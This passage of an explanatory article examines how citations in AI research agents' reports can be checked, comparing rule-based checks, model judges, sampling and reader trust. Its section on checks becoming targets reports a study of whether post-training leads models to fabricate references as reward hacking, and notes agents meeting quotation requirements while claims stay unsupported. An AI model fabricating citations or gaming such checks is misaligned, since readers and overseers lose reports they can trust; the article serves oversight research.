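Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search, from 2 to 150 tool calls. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% for both models at every setting, so someone who monitored only those scores would have missed the decline. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine too many.

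The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper doesn't give the number of citations at each setting. The pass rates with two tool calls could be based on as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4, of which 11 passed, and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6, of which 4 passed. GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 46% to 37% between 10 and 100 calls.

### How far to trust the failure counts

The fact check probably counts too many failures. Its judge fails a citation if the page contradicts the claim or lacks the evidence for it, or if the judge is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. The parser may also create failures. A writer who puts one citation after three sentences may mean it to support only the last, but the parser tests all three against the source.

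The sample may also be smaller than the apparent 130 questions. Every model's success rate at producing a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model attempted about 30.

An agent may have evidence for a claim even when its citation fails. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots, along with controlled tests of the companies' models. They found that some claims rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. Such a claim may be well supported, but its citation is still faulty.

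A strict judge can make the link rule look less useful than it is. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of supported citations and accepted 14% of unsupported ones. A judge with those error rates would fail 46 of Claude Opus 4.5's 200 citations even if only about 15 were unsupported, because it would also reject about 33 supported ones. The dead links would then be nearly a fifth of the real failures. At the same error rates, GPT-5.4 would still have about 100 real failures and no dead links.

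### Existence and support in other studies

*OpenBioRQ* found a similar pattern with different models and a different kind of source. Three agents produced 4,863 citations while answering biomedical questions, and only about 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) led to no record. A model judge compared the real citations with the papers' titles and abstracts and marked 15.9% as not supporting the claim. A judge from another company marked 10.6%. An existence check would find about 4.5% of the failures by the first judge's count, or 6.5% by the second's.

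Neither count includes partially supported citations, which the first judge found to be nearly half of the real ones. Counting them as failures lowers the existence check's share to about 1%. The main uncertainty is again the judging. In a small spot-check, people without medical expertise found fewer unsupported citations than the models did.

This share can be very different in other fields. *OpenBioRQ* cites a study of mathematical writing by language models in which almost 54% of references were fabricated. An existence check would find more than half of the failures in that study, even if none of the real references supported the claims they were cited for.

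Human authors rarely invent references but often misreport what their sources say. According to CIDRAP's figures, the Lancet audit judged about 0.004% of references to be fabricated. Baethge and Jergas put the rate of major quotation errors at 8.0%, which is nearly 2,000 times as high.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because the audit counted references in papers from 2023 to 2026, while the meta-analysis mostly counted quotations in papers published up to 2022. But even Zhao and colleagues' higher estimate for the same archive, 0.27% of references, is about a thirtieth of the rate of major quotation errors.

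### What other rules would add

Rules can also compare quotations and figures with their sources. No study has run a full set of such rules on an agent's faulty citations, so the estimate below combines results from several studies. It separates failures that a rule confirms from those it only flags.

Claude Opus 4.5's 200-citation report has 46 failures, three of which are dead links. We assume the other 43 have the same mix of faults that Sarol and colleagues found in biomedical articles, excluding citations whose purpose was unclear.

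| What is wrong | Expected failures | Settled by a rule | Settled or flagged, cautious estimate | Settled or flagged, generous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link is dead | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A number is wrong | 2 | 0–2 | 1 | 2 |
| The source contains nothing relevant | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| The source took the information from another work | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The source contradicts the claim | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
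| The source is relevant but fails to substantiate the claim | 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The claim oversimplifies the findings | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 3–5 | 10 | 30 |

On these assumptions, rules settle 3 to 5 of the 46 failures (6% to 10% before rounding to whole failures). They settle or flag 10 to 30 (22% to 65%).

The upper figure for settled failures assumes that both wrong numbers are missing from their sources and that the agent meant to copy them, not calculate them.

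Checking quotations finds no additional failures here, because Sarol and colleagues had no category for altered wording. It would probably find few in reports by the strongest models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, but nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's failed, so a quotation check would find many more failures in a report by a model like Haiku 4.5.

The flagging estimates are much less certain, because they rest on judgement about how often each fault leaves a sign that a rule can detect. The cautious estimate assumes that rules flag the dead links, half of the wrong numbers and half of the irrelevant sources, but nothing else. The generous estimate assumes that they flag all the dead links, wrong numbers, irrelevant sources and secondary sources, and about a third of the other faults. A third is plausible at best. Nguyen and Bagci's rule caught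 two of five overstated claims, but a model had to supply its list of suspicious terms.

Irrelevant sources make up much of what the checks flag because a word search can often detect them. In a case from *OpenBioRQ*, an agent reported that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. It named the right trial but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. An existence check would pass the citation because the number leads to a real record, but searching that record for "vaccine" would flag it.

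Agents may not make the same mistakes as human authors. For Claude Opus 4.5, Onweller and colleagues' relevance judge found that about six in every 200 citations linked to a working page that was off topic, half the number in the table. Using that figure would lower both flagging estimates. Sarol and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which fault a citation had.

Other error mixes only modestly change the share of failures that rules can settle. Liu and colleagues classed 9% of the errors in VeriCite, which people made by deliberately distorting correct citations, as numeric. With that share, rules would settle at most about 14% of the 46 failures. For GPT-5.4, with no dead links and Sarol and colleagues' mix, rules would settle between none and 5%. If Claude Opus 4.5 really had only 15 failures, rules could settle just over a fifth of them. Across these cases, rules would settle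 from zero to a little over 20% of failures, and the higher figures require either a judge that rejects many good citations or a weaker agent.

### What flagging costs

Stricter rules can flag more failures, but with more false alarms. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured both for figures from an agent's own experiments, testing successively stricter versions of their checker on 211 hand-labelled figures, 53 of them unsupported. The counts below are calculated from how many figures each version certified, with every uncertified figure counted as flagged.

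| Rule | Unsupported figures flagged (of 53) | Traceable figures flagged (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| The value must appear somewhere in the files | 3 | 0 |
| The value must appear outside large data dumps | 5 | 0 |
| The matching entry's description must also fit the sentence | 45 | 63 |
| The match must also beat nearby decoy values | 46 | 80 |

Searching for the value finds about 6% of the unsupported figures and raises no false alarms. The third rule, which compares descriptions, raises the share to 85% but also flags 40% of the traceable figures. Fewer than half of its flags are correct, so a flag alone doesn't establish that a figure is unsupported. The full checker leaves about three-quarters of the figures in a typical paper for a person or a model to examine.

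Checking citations against the agent's browsing log can produce even more flags. At the rates Singha Roy and colleagues measured, a rule that flagged every citation to a page the agent never opened would flag about 145 of 200 citations by GPT-5.6 Sol and 198 of 200 by Claude Opus 5.5. It would catch nearly all of Claude Opus 5.5's faulty citations only because it would flag nearly all of that model's citations.

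The same trade-off applies to references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested reference checkers in *HALLMARK*, using 2,526 entries and 14 types of fabrication or error. They concluded that every flag still needs human review. The amount of work therefore depends largely on how often a checker flags correct references.

### Estimating what the rules miss

A person can estimate how many failures remain by checking a random sample of the citations that passed every rule.

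Suppose the person checks *n* citations and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the error rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 citations, the limit is 4.9%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size, which gives 5%. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 therefore makes an error rate much above 5% unlikely, but it doesn't show that the unchecked citations are all correct.

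*AtomCite* (2026), a study of citations to particular pages of long documents, did a similar check on 50 of its 1,553 citations labelled as errors and found none mislabelled. Its 95% interval for the share of wrong labels was 0% to 7.3%, so up to 113 of the labels could be wrong. The formula above gives an upper limit of 5.8% for a sample of 50. The study's limit is higher mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval, which is more cautious.

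Estimating a substantial error rate takes a larger sample. For a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, the approximate size is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

If the rate is about 20% and the estimate should be within 5 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.0025, or 246. That is the sample size needed to measure an agent's error rate across many reports. For a single report with 200 citations, a smaller sample is enough because each citation checked leaves fewer unknown.

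| Expected error rate | Margin of error | Citations to check across many reports | Citations to check in one 200-citation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3 points | 315 | 123 |
| 20% | 10 points | 62 | 48 |
| 20% | 5 points | 246 | 111 |
| 50% | 5 points | 385 | 132 |

For a single report, a precise estimate therefore requires checking more than half of the citations. It may then be worth checking them all, which also finds the individual errors. Sampling saves much more work when someone wants to know how reliable an agent is across hundreds of reports.

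Flags can make a reviewer's work more efficient if the reviewer treats flagged and unflagged citations separately. Suppose rules flag 50 of 200 citations. A reviewer checks all 50 and finds 30 errors, then checks a random 60 of the other 150 and finds 6. Each sampled citation represents 2.5 unflagged ones, so the 6 errors represent about 15. The estimated total is 45 errors, of which the rules flagged about two-thirds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the same kind of weighting because they had deliberately labelled extra certified figures.

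A sample that includes several citations from each report must be larger, because citations in the same report tend to share faults. If a reviewer takes 10 citations from each report and the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.1, the sample must be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, which raises the 246 citations to about 468. Taking fewer citations from each of more reports makes this increase smaller.

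A larger sample doesn't correct a reviewer's mistakes. If 1% of citations are wrong and the reviewer catches them all but also rejects 5% of the good ones, the measured error rate will be about 6%, even in a large sample. A second person who checked every apparent error would remove many of these false alarms, and this would take little time when errors are rare.

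## What the division means for people overseeing research agents

Overseers can use citation checks to sort finished reports, or to decide which agents to buy, build or train further. The second use makes agents that pass the checks more common. If a check covers only part of what makes a citation good, agents may improve on that part while the rest stays the same or gets worse.

### When a check becomes a target

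A model is reward hacking when it scores well on a measure but does worse at what the measure is meant to track. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tests whether invented references are an example. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a "base" model. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a stage called post-training. An evaluator who never looks up references can't tell invented ones from real ones, so post-training could reward both.

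The study was preregistered, so its author fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. It compared 12 versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, made up of a base version and three stages of post-training from each of three families. The models answered 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine without a search tool. A third had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Each model answered every question with several prompts, including a plain one and one that asked for at least two citations.

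| Models | Answers with a fabricated citation, plain question | Answers with a fabricated citation, citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Base models rarely cited anything and mostly stopped citing when asked to, so the fall among them isn't a sign of honesty. It also wasn't universal, since one of three models added later was a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations. Including all three shrank the difference to 41.5 points, but the rise among post-trained models barely changed. Answer length doesn't explain that rise, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources raised their fabrication rate only to about 45%.

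The study also tested whether a careless evaluator would encourage this behaviour. It trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. The preference model had no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained answer to the base answer in 86% of pairs from a family of models it had not seen in training. When both answers had the same number of citations, this figure fell to 52%, with ties counted as half, which means the preference model was rewarding the number of citations rather than how convincing they looked.

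The study answers its own question with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models also follow instructions better, and a model that obeys a request for citations it can't look up will invent some, even if training never rewarded invention. The author had also predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure sources, where a model is most likely to guess, but it did not. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

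These models had no search tool and were much smaller than the leading ones, so the rates are a poor guide to current research agents. But the result with the preference model shows why the number of citations is a bad target. An existence check would be an easy way to stop rewarding citations to pages that don't exist. However, an agent rewarded for citing real pages still has no added reason to cite ones that support its claims. Onweller and colleagues found that nearly all links worked and many claims were unsupported, which fits this pattern, though their results don't show that training caused it.

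### Rewarding support with a model judge

Developers could directly reward citations that support the agent's claims, but they would need a model to judge which ones do. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* argues that the direction of the judge's errors matters as much as its overall accuracy. Accepting bad citations rewards the agent for writing them, while rejecting good ones gives it little reason to cite carefully and may teach it to hedge or cite less.

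GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, the two judges with almost the same kappa, show how large the difference can be. The table gives the average reward for a citation under two simple scoring schemes, calculated from each judge's error rates.

| Judge | Citation | 1 point if accepted, 0 if rejected | 1 point if accepted, −1 if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Supported | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Unsupported | 0.14 | −0.72 |
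| GPT-OSS-120B | Supported | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Unsupported | 0.02 | −0.95 |

In the first scheme, even an unsupported citation gets a positive reward on average, and that reward is about six times as large with GPT-5.4-mini as with GPT-OSS-120B. Subtracting a point for each rejection removes the incentive to add unsupported citations. But with GPT-OSS-120B, it also reduces the average reward for a well-supported citation to almost zero, so an agent would do about as well by not citing.

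A person who reviews flags can correct a judge's mistakes one at a time, but in training, a consistent mistake would push the agent in the same direction over thousands of examples. This is a prediction, since the researchers measured the judges but did not train an agent on their verdicts. The earlier work they cite is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains under a weak judge did not carry over to a panel of stronger judges, while Burns and colleagues found that a strong model can learn a lot from a weaker supervisor.

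The most expensive of the eight judges cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest but wasn't clearly better at judging support. It is probably more useful to choose a judge by how often it accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones than by price, and to evaluate the trained agent with a different judge and a sample that people have checked.

### Failures outside any claim-citation pair

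A check on claim-citation pairs starts from the citations in a report, so it can't detect evidence that the report leaves out. Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) showed how much damage such omissions can do. It traced the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce and are injured by beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed the belief, a total of 242 papers and 675 citations.

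The belief gained unfounded authority partly because authors tended not to cite papers that weakened or refuted it, which Greenberg calls citation bias. Papers with no data on the question amplified the belief by repeating it. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as if it were fact, a form of what Greenberg calls invention. The same distortions appeared in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where they sometimes helped to justify funding.

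A support check could catch a citation that changes "may injure" to "injures". It would pass later papers that cite the altered version, because that version does state what they claim. It would pass most amplification for the same reason. It would miss citation bias, because the contrary papers aren't in the reference list.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a publishing blog, noted that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory and that two of these used the same data without citing each other. It also misreported the study by saying the damaged muscles were in Alzheimer's patients. A word search would miss this error because the study's abstract also mentions Alzheimer's disease.

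Other fields have similar problems. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters of the surgery cited each other heavily, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from this chemical, used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none.

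Research agents could reproduce these imbalances. Tay's *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* describes a tool that identifies a topic's foundational papers by which ones other relevant papers cite most. In Greenberg's network, that method would favour the papers that supported the belief.

One-sidedness can be measured, at least crudely. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested public search and research systems in August 2025 on 303 questions, 168 of them on debated topics. A model split each answer into statements and, for the debated topics, labelled each statement as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. They also measured citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, as decided by a model judge.

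| System | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 0% |

Citation accuracy is a poor guide to balance. The system with the most accurate citations was one-sided on more than half of the debate questions, while the system with the least accurate citations in this table was never one-sided. The exact figures are less certain than this conclusion, because the judge's support decisions correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases.

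The measure of one-sidedness also has limits. Many questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", so a one-sided answer may have followed the question's slant. An answer passes if it includes even one weak sentence for the other side. On a settled question, an answer that gives both sides equal room could mislead more than a one-sided one.

Software can use an agent's log to list the pages that the agent opened but did not cite, and a reviewer can look through them for contrary evidence. This won't reveal a study that the agent never retrieved.

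Uncited claims are another gap. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, note that many tests of research agents check only sentences with citations, although writers often cite a source once and then build on it. Suppose a report cites Okafor and Lind for the nine-minute difference and later adds, without a citation, "Melatonin therefore has a modest effect on how quickly nurses fall asleep." In *DEER*, a model identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on and gives the claim their citations:

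*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ *C*(*r*₁) ∪ *C*(*r*₂) ∪ …

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in sentence *s*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are earlier sentences that *s* relies on, and *V*(*s*) is the full set of sources to check. The citation to Okafor and Lind would also apply to the later sentence about melatonin, and a model would judge whether the article supports that sentence.

The models that Han and colleagues tested found about 90% of the claims in a report, and the best setting for judging support had an F1 of 0.92. Sorting claims into *DEER*'s six types was much less accurate, with an F1 between 0.65 and 0.69, and the type determines whether a claim is checked against sources at all. A claim with no identifiable support anywhere in the report is not checked, even though it may be the claim that most needs a source.

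A conclusion can also be stronger than the evidence for it. A report might correctly cite one trial for the nine minutes, another for a lack of serious side effects over four weeks, and a survey for the finding that nurses liked the treatment. If it then concludes that melatonin is a safe and effective long-term treatment, that conclusion is unjustified even though all three pairs pass. Singha Roy and colleagues' results suggest that such overstatement is common.

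### Citations and readers' trust

Readers could catch some of these failures by opening the sources, but the agent was supposed to save them that work. If finding and reading the relevant passage takes five minutes, checking a report with 200 citations takes almost 17 hours. Tay cites the effort of checking ten pages of generated text as one reason for not using such reports as literature reviews.

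Experiments suggest that most readers check very little. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant search results, and others were drawn at random from other participants' questions.

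People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked a citation on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though checking only meant hovering over a number to see the web address. Those who checked reported less trust, perhaps because sceptical people check more.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger preregistered experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. The participants rated AI-written search results on topics such as vaccines and gun control. Reference links raised their trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and invalid or invented links raised both as much as valid ones. People who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them.

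Ouyang and Narechania (2026) ran a much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, which asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems. The students still hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references for every system. For ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

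None of these studies showed readers the results of a citation check. A label such as "all 200 references verified" would probably raise trust further, since bare links already do. But when Li and Aral coloured parts of the text to show how confident the AI was, people trusted it less, even when some of the colouring showed high confidence. An overseer who wants to display check results should therefore test how readers respond to them. A label that states what the check established, such as "this page exists", would at least be accurate.

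Good writing may add to the false impression. Han and colleagues had a model score reports from 1 to 10 with expert guidance. OpenAI's deep research system averaged 7.7 for format and style but 5.3 for the soundness of its analysis, and the other research systems showed a similar gap.

### Human error, better judges and real references

One reply is that human authors make these mistakes too. In medicine, they misquote their sources about one time in six. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes an ecology study in which 7.2% of 306 citations did not support the claim at all. An agent with an 8% error rate would be no worse per citation than many journals.

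Agents produce far more citations than human authors do. If 8% of citations were unsupported, a team that generates 100 reports a day with 200 citations each would receive 1,600 unsupported citations daily. Human errors also come from many authors with different habits, whereas copies of one model may well misread the same paper in the same way. This is a difference of degree, because Greenberg's network shows that people also copy one another's mistakes.

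Another reply is that model judges are improving, so they may soon catch the failures that rules miss. Better judges would help check whether sources support the claims that cite them, and using several could help more if they make different mistakes. Suppose 80 of 1,000 citations are unsupported and a judge accepts 14% of those 80. About 11 would get through. A second judge with the same error rate would accept one or two of those 11 if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, and all 11 if both judges made the same mistakes.

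Some evidence suggests that a verdict is more reliable when judges agree on it. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, six models from three companies made 1,248 decisions about relevance and support. They were unanimous on 870, and a human reviewer confirmed all of those. Where the models disagreed about support, each matched the human label only 43% to 67% of the time. The reviewer was checking the models' decisions, however, which may have made confirmation more likely. The researchers had also planted many of the errors in the test. An agent's own misreading is harder to catch, because a judge built on a similar model may misread the source in the same way.

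Fabricated references are worth fixing even if the other failures remain, because they waste the time of anyone who looks for them and other authors may copy them. Fixing them also takes fairly little work. Link checking removed most dead links in the test described earlier. Tay describes a stricter design, in which software gives each retrieved passage an identifier, the model cites only the identifier, and software replaces it with the full reference. If the model invents an identifier, the lookup fails and the software can flag it. Tay considers invented references a largely solved problem in academic search tools, but unsupported claims still a hard one.

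Removing fabricated references makes a report's remaining errors harder to notice, because readers no longer find dead links that would alert them to a problem. Fabricated references should still be removed, but a fall in their number shouldn't be reported as an equal gain in faithfulness.

Tay's solution is to use the reports to get an overview of an unfamiliar field and then read the papers, so that individual errors do less harm. That suits a researcher who intends to read the papers anyway, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on a report's conclusion or who oversees more reports than anyone could read.

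### What overseers can require

Overseers can automate more of the checking by changing what an agent must submit. Each requirement below gives software something definite to compare.

| Requirement | What a rule can then check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An exact quotation and its location for every cited claim | Whether the words occur at that place in the source | Whether the quotation, read in context, supports the claim |
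| A dated copy of every source | Whether the text is the same one the agent used | Whether the source is reliable |
| A run identifier and file entry for every figure | Whether the named entry contains the value | Whether that run measured what the sentence describes |
| For every uncited conclusion, a list of the sentences it rests on | Whether the list exists and leads to cited sentences | Whether the conclusion follows from them |
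| A list of pages opened but not cited | Whether the list matches the log | Whether any of those pages contradicts the report |
| A plan saved before the work starts | Whether each planned search or run took place | Whether the plan was adequate |

Run identifiers would probably make the largest difference for agents that run experiments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker had to match each sentence to one of many entries. If the agent has to name the entry, the software can compare the reported value directly with the recorded one, and a reviewer who doubts the match knows which file to open.

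The requirement to list supporting sentences has a precedent in *Micropublications*, a proposal for biomedical papers to carry data linking each claim to the statements, methods and results behind it. Software could then trace a claim through many papers to the original experiments. In a case like Greenberg's, this would show that a belief repeated in dozens of papers rested on a few experiments, several of them from one laboratory.

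Copies of sources raise storage and copyright problems, and an overseer may have to keep them private. They are still valuable because without them a reviewer can't tell whether an agent misread a page or the page changed later.

These requirements can become targets too. Zhang and colleagues' test showed that a model can attach an exact quotation to nearly every claim and still leave most of the claims only partly supported. Overseers who add a requirement therefore still need people to read a random sample of the citations that meet it.

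The requirements in the table don't reveal evidence that the agent never looked for. A report on melatonin could include every required quotation, copy and run identifier and still omit the one large trial that found no effect. To discover the omission, someone has to search the literature again without starting from the report's references.
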